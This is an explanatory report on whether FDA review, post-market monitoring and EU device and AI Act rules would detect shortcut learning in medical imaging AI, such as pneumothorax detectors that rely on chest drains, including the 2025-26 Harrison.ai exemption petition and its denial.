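According to the draft, one test site is generally not enough, and at least three geographically diverse sites in the United States may be appropriate. OsteoDetect's single test site would fall short. The FDA is also cautious about foreign data because patients, medical practice and disease prevalence may differ from those in the United States.

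The FDA asks companies to plan their subgroup analyses before the test. Its list of subgroups includes sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors". The groups don't have to be large enough for a statistically conclusive result unless the company makes a specific claim about one of them. Allowing smaller groups makes the analysis affordable, but a serious weakness in one of them could be mistaken for chance. If the company lacks information about a patient characteristic, it can explain why and justify using the data anyway.

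Some of the FDA's advice covers faults that a subgroup table would miss. Software that rejects poor-quality images may be excluding difficult patients, which inflates its score. The FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected image wrong. It also notes that heat maps and other explanations can significantly mislead users, and asks companies to test these explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam take a similar position.

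For the public, the draft proposes an optional model card, a short standard description of a device that includes its test data, accuracy and known biases or failures. The FDA's example card describes an invented device that screens for a heart condition using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The fictional company tests it on 25,000 patients from five health systems and reports results by race, age, recording machine and site. That is far more information than most companies publish, but the FDA calls the two training hospitals A and B and the five test sites A to E, so a reader can't tell whether two of the hospitals supplied both training and test data.

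None of this is binding. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The document also appears to have still been a draft in early December 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. In April, Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said staff were considering public comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). On 1 October, the agency made finishing the document a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

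### A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains

To see which of these requirements would catch a shortcut, suppose a company has a pneumothorax detector that performs like CheXNet, with an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. The company applies to sell it as triage software that moves X-rays of collapsed lungs to the front of the queue. It follows the draft guidance and tests the model at three American hospitals that supplied no training data.

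Testing at separate hospitals would probably not expose the fault, because doctors at all three use drains. If 55%, 60% and 65% of the pneumothorax cases at the three hospitals have drains, the AUCs will be about 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. A reviewer would see consistent results at three unfamiliar sites, which is normally a good sign. Results by scanner, age and sex would also look consistent if drains were about as common in each group.

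The comparison with a predicate might not help either. If the older product was tested on a similar mixture of treated and untreated patients, the new one could match its scores and be substantially equivalent. The main measure for triage software, the average wait for X-rays showing a pneumothorax, also might not reveal the problem, because it would fall even if most of the patients who moved up the queue had already been treated.

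A study of doctors reading with and without the software, like the one for OsteoDetect, would be a somewhat better safeguard. The drain is visible to the doctors too, so they would probably recognise most of the treated cases without help. The software would add little, and the company might fail to show an improvement. But no one could tell from a disappointing result that drains were the reason.

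The binding requirement on clinically relevant confounders is the one most likely to expose the shortcut. If the company or a reviewer names chest drains as a confounder, the company must include enough cases without drains to estimate the model's performance on them, and the application will show the AUC of 0.77. This takes little work, as the maker of Annalise CXR showed by reanalysing its existing test results, but somebody has to think of drains first. The draft guidance mentions scanners, sites and rulers, but drains are not specific to any of these.

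A reviewer who read the intended use strictly could also catch the fault. Triage software is meant to find undiagnosed patients, and a patient with a drain has normally been diagnosed already. The reviewer could therefore ask the company to leave treated patients out of the test, much as the FDA's hypothetical heart study leaves out patients with pacemakers. But a company may instead treat everyone in the hospital's archive as representative. Rule 892.2090, for example, calls for test data that represent the "typical patient population", and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that in a large hospital the typical patient with a pneumothorax may well have a drain.

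The early COVID-19 detectors would have had much more difficulty under the draft guidance. Their makers would have had to explain why the diseased and healthy images came from different collections, a problem that closely resembles the FDA's own example of confounding. The guidance is better suited to shortcuts specific to one hospital than to those that result from medical care everywhere.

### What the public can find out

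The FDA publishes summaries of most of its decisions, but not the full applications. Researchers studying how companies tested their products usually have to rely on these summaries, and several teams have counted what they include.

In August 2026 Abulibdeh and colleagues published *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which covers devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. HealthDay (2026) reported that only 2.5% of them had links to registered prospective trials. The team found trial registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it may have missed trials that companies registered but did not link. A trial of patient outcomes is also a higher standard than the special controls, which mainly concern whether doctors read images more accurately or sooner.

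*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* is more informative about confounders. The table shows the share of the paper's 691 devices for which the researchers found each item.

| Information reported | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Location of test sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics | 31 | 4.5% |

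Among devices with a reported number of sites, the median was four, which would meet the draft guidance's suggestion of at least three. But at least a quarter of these devices had two sites or fewer, and for more than 80% of all the devices, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell how many there were. The study covers devices authorised up to 2023, before the draft guidance appeared, so it can't show whether companies have since disclosed more.

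Earlier studies found similar gaps. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, Siontis and colleagues reviewed 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Companies stated that they had done no clinical performance study for almost a quarter of the devices, and the summaries for almost another fifth did not make clear whether there had been one. Allegretto reports in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* that Khunte and colleagues had already found that very few summaries of imaging devices describe the patients or machines used in testing.

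The FDA may have received figures that are missing from a public summary. Companies write the summaries for 510(k) devices and can leave out trade secrets, and reviewers can ask for more information than the public sees. The studies are therefore strong evidence of poor disclosure but only weak evidence of poor testing.

Hospitals cannot easily fill the gap from the medical literature. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) examined 545 published studies of radiology products on sale. Only 77 (14%) reported both how many patients were in a group defined by age, sex or race and how the product performed for that group. Hospitals routinely record age, sex and race, but not whether a patient has a chest drain. The difference in OsteoDetect's results before and after surgery is public only because Imagen recorded which patients had had an operation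 and the FDA published the figures.

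## The 2025-26 petition to skip FDA review, and monitoring after sale

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind Annalise CXR, petitioned the FDA to let experienced makers of imaging software sell new products without another 510(k) review if they monitored those products after sale. The fairness of this exchange depends partly on whether monitoring can find the shortcuts that testing before sale misses.

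### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered all four types of software in the table of special controls. According to the FDA's notice on govinfo, a company with a 510(k) clearance for triage software could sell more triage software without another clearance. A clearance for any of the other three types would cover the company's future products of all three types. A company with a cleared program for mammograms could then have started selling one for lung nodules. Companies could still file a 510(k) if they preferred.

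Under the new conditions Harrison.ai offered, companies would need a monitoring plan and software that let hospitals export its results. They could sell only to sites that trained their staff, and the main users would have to be qualified to read the images without help. The special controls would still apply, including the duty to test for clinically relevant confounders, but no FDA reviewer would check the test results before the product went on sale. In its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company estimated that the affected product categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

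The petition's main argument was that American patients have access to much less AI than patients elsewhere. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece supporting the petition's aim, points out that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised for only five in the United States. The narrower version is less useful because a radiologist checks a chest X-ray for everything at once. The piece also cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Harrison.ai says the FDA's demands for evidence lead companies to cut down their products for the American market.

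That is a real drawback, but wide availability isn't evidence that products work. Moleanalyzer pro was already on sale in Europe when the Heidelberg team found that surgical ink more than tripled its false alarms. A narrow American authorisation also doesn't have to make a model more prone to shortcuts. Seah and colleagues credited Annalise CXR's good results on X-rays without chest drains to its training on all 124 findings, and a company can train a model on all of them while selling detection of only five.

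The law required the FDA to publish the petition and take comments for 60 days. The petition would have counted as granted if the agency hadn't responded within 180 days of receiving it.

One of the FDA's usual criteria for an exemption is especially relevant to shortcuts. If a change in a device could affect its safety, users must be able to detect the change readily, by eye or through routine testing, before it causes harm. If they can't, the change must not materially increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

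### Conditions and objections

The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association with more than 40,000 members, neither endorsed nor opposed the petition, but listed conditions that the FDA should impose if it granted the request. One was a public model card for every exempted product, because the FDA would no longer publish a 510(k) summary. Without such summaries, nobody outside the company would know about a result like OsteoDetect's high false alarm rate after surgery.

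The college also wanted companies to take part in an independent national registry that would compare each product's performance across hospitals and report it by patient group and technical group. Hospitals would have to agree by contract to contribute data. Of the college's conditions, the registry is the most likely to expose a scanner shortcut. The college runs such a registry, Assess-AI, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also warned that hospitals receive no dedicated payment for monitoring AI, and that small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

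The college also argued that the FDA could accept tests of the software alone, instead of studies showing that doctors do better with it, as long as only qualified doctors used the exempted software. That could have made shortcuts harder to find. A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains is more likely to do poorly in a study with doctors than in a test of the software alone, because doctors can see the drains too. Harrison.ai has since asked for the same change to ordinary 510(k) reviews.

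The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), opposed the exemption. It argued that software failures can go unnoticed, because a missed finding or a patient placed too low in the queue doesn't look like a malfunction. It also rejected the idea that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product, since a company that makes a good mammogram model may not make a good lung nodule model. The hip fracture studies support this argument. The Adelaide model passed a demanding test for confounders and still missed a quarter of the fractures at Stanford until its developers changed the threshold.

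The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, also strongly opposed the petition, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket*. It said that the existing review filters out algorithms that could harm patients. The companies Lunit and Quibim supported the petition, and Lunit said it would keep "unproven manufacturers" from entering the market indiscriminately. That would also have protected established companies from new competitors. But RevealDx, which had just obtained its own clearance, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely because monitoring after sale was not yet well established.

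### The denial, and an earlier attempt

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before it would have been granted by default. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a 16-page letter that rejects the petition's main premises. The FDA wrote that a company with a clearance may have no experience of the processes used to develop the cleared product, and that those processes may not suit its next product. Software that finds suspicious areas also needs different tests from software that judges whether an area is cancer, so a clearance for one type provides little information about the other.

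To support this, the agency reported that over several years it had put every 510(k) submission in one category of detection and diagnosis software on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the denial, Harrison.ai took these holds as a sign that the FDA should re-examine its demands. The holds alone don't show whether it should, since a reviewer might put a submission on hold over a dangerous flaw or over a minor disagreement about statistics. But the holds are a reason not to let companies with one clearance judge their later tests on their own.

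The FDA also objected that companies would decide for themselves how to handle a product's risks, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate their monitoring plans. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the agency argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption and that doing so would be against the public interest.

According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition built on a proposal from the first Trump administration. On 15 January 2021, days before it left office, the administration proposed ending 510(k) review for a wide range of products, including AI and computer-aided detection software. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April, saying it lacked adequate scientific support. Officials found no evidence that the health department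 had consulted the FDA before publishing the proposal.

Harrison.ai's proposal was more cautious because it required an earlier clearance and a monitoring plan. But both proposals treated a small number of adverse event reports as a sign of safety, and the FDA did not accept that argument in 2026 either. By then Trump was president again and had told the agency to remove barriers for health AI companies, so appointees of both parties had opposed the idea.

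### Could monitoring find a shortcut?

Suppose a hospital uses a pneumothorax detector with the same weakness as CheXNet to decide which X-rays radiologists read first. In a year, the hospital sees 200 patients with a pneumothorax, 120 of whom already have a chest drain. The software flags 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without, the same rates as CheXNet at the lenient threshold in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

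| Pneumothorax cases | Total | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 120 | 119 | 1 |
| Without a drain | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 187 | 13 |

The hospital's overall sensitivity is about 94%. If the maker also reported 94% before sale, a monitoring programme that looks for a drop in performance won't detect the fault, because the software had the same fault in the original test and the mixture of patients was the same. Radiologists will still read the 12 X-rays that the software missed, but later than they should, because treated patients have moved ahead in the queue.

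Comparing results for patients with and without drains would make the fault obvious within a year, but only if someone thought to record which patients had them. The maker could have made the same comparison before sale, without exposing any patients to the fault. So monitoring has little advantage over a well-designed test before sale when a shortcut works at every hospital.

Monitoring is much more useful for a shortcut that depends on one hospital's equipment. Each new customer is in effect another external test, and a registry could compare far more hospitals than the three the FDA's draft guidance suggests. If a model treats one make of scanner as a sign of disease, its errors should change when a hospital buys another make. Monitoring could catch this even if no hospital in the original test used the new make.

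To find such a fault, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for the images the software cleared as well as those it flagged. Checking only the flagged images shows how many alarms are false but not which cases the software missed. Confirmation can also be slow or invasive. In its denial, the FDA gave the example of mammograms, where a doctor often needs a biopsy to learn whether the software was right to flag a suspicious area.

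Diagnoses are easier to get from the radiologist's report, but the report isn't independent if the radiologist saw the software's output first. If the radiologist accepts a wrong output, the error is counted as a correct result. A program that extracts diagnoses from reports can also introduce errors, as Rafferty and Rajan found in public X-ray collections.

The hospital would also need records of which scanner and ward each image came from and any earlier treatment the patient had had. These records are often incomplete, as they were in the hip fracture study. The hospital would need the software's original scores, not just its flags, to tell whether the model ranks patients badly or has the wrong threshold for that hospital. Harrison.ai's condition that hospitals be able to export results would have helped, depending on how much detail the export included.

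Small hospitals have too few cases to detect the problem. In a hospital with 20 pneumothorax patients a year, eight of them without drains, the software in the example would miss about one of those eight on average, which could easily seem due to chance. A registry can combine cases from many hospitals, but it must still report each hospital's results separately, because pooling can inflate a score, as it did in the pneumonia study.

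Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis may not be known until the software has already contributed to a mistake. A radiologist can notice a single error, but Oakden-Rayner found the chest drain problem by reviewing many errors together, which few hospitals pay anyone to do.

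### Adverse event reports and recalls

Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. A recall is a separate step in which a company corrects a product or removes it from use.

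This system works best when a device visibly breaks. A missed diagnosis leads to a report only if someone discovers the mistake, suspects that the software contributed and connects it to the patient's injury. In its denial, the FDA noted that false positives and similar performance failures don't appear in the records as adverse events (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The agency added that its reviews before sale may help keep the number of recalls and reports low. If so, a good record under the existing system can't show what would happen without those reviews.

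Counts of recalls and adverse event reports provide little information. For example, when the FDA proposed moving some older detection software to a lower risk class, it found only three recalls, none in the most serious category, and one adverse event report since the first approval in June 1998, according to RAPS.

The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA* (2026) cites a large study in which detection software for mammograms did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate. Some radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used it. Earlier research had found that the software increased false positives and led doctors to call more women back for further tests, without a clear reduction in deaths. Researchers discovered this by comparing large numbers of mammograms read with and without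 the software. Individual incident reports could not have provided this comparison.

It is unclear whether any recall or adverse event report for an imaging model has ever identified a shortcut as the cause. An adverse event report usually concerns one patient, and one missed pneumothorax isn't enough to show that the model relied on chest drains. A company that recalls software for missing too many cases may also describe the errors without investigating which features led to them. Finding no mention of shortcuts in these records would therefore be poor evidence that they are rare in products on sale.

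### Updates agreed in advance

Instead of the exemption, the FDA pointed companies towards predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which allow a company to make agreed changes without a new submission. The company sends the plan with its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

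According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI devices in 2019, Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the agency issued final, non-binding guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion to use PCCPs but said they don't solve its main problem, the amount of evidence needed to bring software that detects many findings to market. That seems right, since a plan for updating a cleared product doesn't replace the evidence needed to clear a much broader one.

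A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could help a company quickly fix a model that relies on a shortcut. The company could retrain a pneumothorax model on more patients without chest drains, run the agreed tests and send the new version to hospitals. But retraining can also make the model rely more on a shortcut, and the tests will detect this only if they measure performance separately for the relevant groups, such as patients with and without drains.

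Suppose 60% of the pneumothorax cases in a test set have drains, and an update raises the AUC for those cases from 0.94 to 0.98 but lowers it from 0.77 to 0.75 for cases without drains. If both groups are compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.89. A plan that requires only a better overall score would allow the update, even though it made the model worse for undiagnosed patients.

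The agreed tests should also cover confounders that did not affect the previous version, because a retrained model can start relying on different ones, as the knee X-ray models did.

RSNA wants the FDA to make PCCPs mandatory and to require detailed version histories. It also asked for long-term access to old versions, so that hospitals could investigate a change in results. A hospital could then run both versions on the same X-rays and compare the scores, which would rule out a change in patients as the explanation. RSNA also wants hospitals to be able to report problems directly to the FDA and request changes to a PCCP, because a vendor can't always observe how its software behaves alongside other products.

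### Work on a monitoring method

In September 2025, a month before Harrison.ai filed its petition, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The comment period ended in December. Congress separately ordered the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices after sale. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 brief describes both steps but no resulting policy or requirement. The FDA asked about monitoring again in August 2026, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices.

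There is little research to build on. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues found posted results from registered prospective trials for only 12 devices. Such trials could supply some of the confirmed diagnoses that hospitals rarely collect in routine care.

In November 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, announced that it would work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals. It is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate the devices after installation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). It isn't clear whether the project grew out of the 2025 request for comments. Marcus Schabacker, speaking for ECRI, urged hospitals buying AI to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to switch a device off.

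## What EU law asks of the same products

In the European Union, no public agency examines most imaging software before it goes on sale. The manufacturer tests the product, declares that it meets EU requirements and applies the CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a private notified body checks the manufacturer's work first. The Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, sets these rules. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, will add duties on training data and robustness, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

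### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The 1993 directive that preceded the regulation had no classification rule for standalone software. Manufacturers used the general rules for powered devices, which often allowed them to choose class I, the lowest. Class I manufacturers normally declare conformity themselves, so a company could start selling a program that analysed medical images without any outside check.

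Rule 11 of the regulation covers software. It puts a program in class IIa if people use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and in a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm. Several other requirements depend on the class.

| Class | Software covered by Rule 11 | Notified body | High-risk under the AI Act | Public summary of clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
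| I | No role in diagnosis, treatment or monitoring | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| IIa | Informs diagnosis or treatment | Yes | Yes | No |
| IIb | Decisions could lead to serious deterioration or surgery | Yes | Yes | No |
| III | Decisions could lead to death or irreversible deterioration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In its guide *Software as Medical Device in Europe*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected a significant portion of standalone medical software to fall in classes IIa to III.

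Read literally, Rule 11 points to class IIb for a product like Moleanalyzer pro, because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary surgical excision, and to class III, because a missed melanoma can kill. NICE nevertheless listed the product in the lower class IIa in 2023. It may still have had a certificate under the old directive, which could remain valid for some years.

Guidance on Rule 11 from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities chaired by the European Commission, also allows a lower class for some software. The group suggests classifying software by how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software determines what the doctor does. Software that analyses images to guide treatment of an acute stroke belongs in class III, while software that only informs a doctor's decision can stay in class IIa.

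Some older products do not yet have to meet the new rules. The EU has extended the transition several times, as the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) notes. A program that was in class I under the directive can stay on sale without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028, if its maker applied for one in 2024 and doesn't significantly change the design or intended purpose. Retraining a model to remove a shortcut might count as a significant change, which gives the maker a reason not to retrain it.

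### Accuracy, misuse and clinical evidence

Annex I of the regulation sets safety and performance requirements for everything from bandages to pacemakers, so its wording is general. Diagnostic devices must have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose". Software must offer "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", and developers must follow the state of the art when they verify and validate it. Annex I doesn't mention training data or confounders, while the American special controls at least mention clinically relevant confounders.

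The provisions on risk are more useful against shortcuts. A manufacturer must identify hazards and estimate their risks, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then deal with those risks first by safer design, then by protective measures such as alarms, and only then by warnings and training. A company that knows its pneumothorax model relies on chest drains therefore can't just add a warning to the manual if retraining would solve the problem. But the duty covers only known and foreseeable hazards.

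The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented review of the evidence that the device works and is safe. The manufacturer decides how much evidence it needs and must justify that level, which has to suit what the device is like and what it is for, according to the consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX. The notified body can reject the level the manufacturer proposes.

For most devices, the evidence is clinical data on the device itself or an equivalent product. Johner Institute's *Clinical evaluation of software* argues that this often makes little sense for software, and points to an alternative in MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR)/Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020). The guidance divides the evidence into three parts: valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. A pneumothorax detector that relies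 on chest drains, as CheXNet does, shows how each part would work.

Valid clinical association means that the software's output corresponds to a real medical condition, on grounds that are well founded or that doctors accept. The test does not cover whether the model produced that output by responding to the disease or to something else in the image. The company could cite textbooks showing that doctors diagnose a collapsed lung from an X-ray, but that evidence would not show that the model relies on drains.

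Technical performance is the ability to produce the intended output accurately and reliably from the input data. MDCG includes generalisability in this, meaning whether results from the test data hold for the wider population the product is meant for. An external test is the obvious evidence, and it could expose a model's reliance on scanner differences but would probably miss its reliance on chest drains.

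Clinical performance is the ability to give clinically relevant results for the intended purpose. The company tests the software in the target population and reports measures such as sensitivity and specificity. It can often use images that a hospital already has. Choosing the right population is the best protection against the drain shortcut. Like an FDA reviewer, a careful assessor could reject a test set full of treated patients if the product is meant to find undiagnosed patients. However, the guidance is not legally binding, and a company could describe its target population as adults who have a chest X-ray.

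### What a notified body checks

A manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. The notified body audits the company's quality system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) and examines the technical documentation, which contains the test results and the clinical evaluation. An assessor can therefore ask how the company chose its test images or why it left out a group of patients. Certificates last up to five years, and the notified body audits the company at least once a year.

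A notified body assesses the documentation of every class III device. For class IIb software, it assesses at least one representative device from each generic group, and for class IIa, at least one from each broader category. It then samples others over time. A company with a certificate covering class IIa software may therefore be able to start selling another product in that category before anyone outside the company has studied its test results.

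This is close to what Harrison.ai asked the FDA to allow. The FDA's objection, that success with one product is weak evidence about the next, also applies to the European system. But the European company is still audited every year and must tell its notified body about substantial changes to its range of devices.

Notified bodies also differ in how they work. EU governments want more uniform practices and welcome stronger oversight, according to the Council of the EU. The European Commission proposed that teams of national and outside experts help monitor notified bodies, though several governments worried about the cost. *MedTech Monthly* (2026) reports that the Commission separately adopted a regulation in May 2026 meant to make assessments more predictable, transparent and consistent. Its publisher, the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, welcomed the regulation.

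Notified bodies' assessment reports are confidential, so researchers can't tell how often assessors look for shortcuts, for example by asking for results broken down by scanner or treatment.

### Duties after sale

The regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect data on a device's performance throughout its life. Their sources must include specialist literature, user feedback and public information about similar devices. A manufacturer therefore has to take account of a published study that finds a fault in its product, even if no hospital has complained. It must use what it learns to update the risk assessment, the clinical evaluation and, where necessary, the design.

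Manufacturers summarise the findings in a safety report, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include malfunctions or inadequate performance that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" death or serious harm. The word "indirectly" matters because imaging software can injure a patient only through someone's decision.

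A missed cancer could count as a serious incident, but as in the United States, someone first has to notice it and connect it to the software. False alarms will mostly count as less serious incidents, which manufacturers report only when they become significantly more frequent or severe, and a shortcut present in the model from the start doesn't cause such an increase.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

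The AI Act regulates AI by use and risk rather than by industry. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws and must undergo outside assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, and it requires outside assessment for imaging software in class IIa or above, so that software is high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that only the narrow category of self-certified devices may not be high-risk.

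In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or efficiency. This could help the maker of a scanner with a built-in AI scheduling tool, but it makes no difference to a pneumothorax detector, because the detector is itself the product.

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Three of its requirements are especially relevant to shortcuts:

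- Developers must examine their data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons", and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.
- The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors".
- The data must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires.

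The requirement to look for bias is the closest EU law comes to a duty to look for shortcuts. Article 10 of the AI Act lists harm to health and safety separately from discrimination, so a link between melanoma and surgical ink in the training images should qualify as bias. But the Act doesn't define the term, and a company could argue that a feature found in every clinic is simply part of the data.

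Representative data can preserve a shortcut. In Munich, chest drains were far more common in patients with a pneumothorax than in others. A training set that reproduced this pattern would represent the hospital well, but a model trained on it would learn to rely on drains. To weaken the link, a developer would have to make the data less representative of the hospital, for example by adding patients who have drains but no pneumothorax. The phrase "in view of the intended purpose", which follows the requirement for representative data, gives the developer some room to do this.

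Article 10 would have been more effective against the COVID-19 detectors of 2020. It requires developers to manage and document where their data came from, how they prepared and labelled it, and what they assumed it measured. A developer who took all the images of diseased patients from one collection and all the images of healthy patients from another would have had to record that, and an assessor could have seen the problem without special knowledge of lungs. The article also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, which matters for labels taken from radiologists' reports because experts often dispute them.

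Article 15 requires finished high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment". A new make of scanner or a scale bar in a photograph could reasonably count as an inconsistency in the environment. A chest drain is harder to fit into this wording, because it is a normal part of treatment and the model is behaving exactly as it did in training.

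Neither article prescribes a test. A company could satisfy an assessor with a paired test, a matched test set, results from several hospitals or perhaps only a written argument. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, but they are late, which is one reason the European Union gives for postponing the duties.

### Meeting both laws at once

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions about how the AI Act and the device rules apply together. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy summary, a manufacturer can add the AI Act's controls to its existing quality system, technical file and monitoring instead of keeping two sets of paperwork, provided it fully meets both laws. High-risk status under the AI Act doesn't change the device's class, so a class IIa product stays in class IIa.

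One notified body can assess both sets of requirements if it is competent to assess AI. Under the Omnibus, a body already designated for medical devices can assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties apply to medical devices. To continue after that, a body will also need a designation under the AI Act, and the Omnibus allows a single application for both designations.

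The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus also extended this permission to hospitals that use such systems, so a hospital could check whether a product performs worse for patients of a particular ethnic background. Data on scanners or chest drains would rarely raise the same legal question on its own. The usual obstacle to using that data is that nobody recorded it.

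### The position in December 2026

All of the AI Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm CMS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for standalone high-risk systems, the Act's other main high-risk group.

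A system already on sale when the duties begin generally doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. As with the older class I devices, this gives manufacturers a reason to leave a faulty model alone rather than retrain it.

The more contentious question was whether the duties should apply directly to medical devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B laws, most of the Act doesn't apply, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices from Section A to Section B. National governments wanted devices to stay subject to both the AI Act and medical device law, and the May 2026 deal adopted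 their position, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.

Machinery did move to Section B. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must now write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and that those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe argued for doing the same with medical devices. Its example was software that detects cancer in tissue samples, whose maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety. A separate procedure for the AI component would, it argued, duplicate this work without adding a meaningful check on patient safety. The argument is reasonable about procedure, since assessing the same sensitivity figure twice would be wasteful. But Article 10 is more explicit than the device rules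 about examining training data for bias, and this adds a meaningful check for shortcuts.

As a compromise, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for a product if the product's own law gives equivalent protection. Limiting Article 10 in this way would be hard to justify under the current wording of the device rules.

The Commission reopened the question on 16 December 2025 by proposing a separate bill that would revise the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The bill would create one set of rules for AI devices by limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. Several governments supported this in June 2026, the Council of the EU reported, although some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. How much protection remained would depend on how the Commission used those powers.

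Other parts of the bill would reduce notified bodies' involvement with lower-risk devices and let manufacturers use more kinds of evidence. Several governments were cautious about the combined effect. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) also lists changes to Annex VIII, which contains Rule 11. Classification matters because a program moved down to class I would normally no longer need an outside assessment or count as high-risk.

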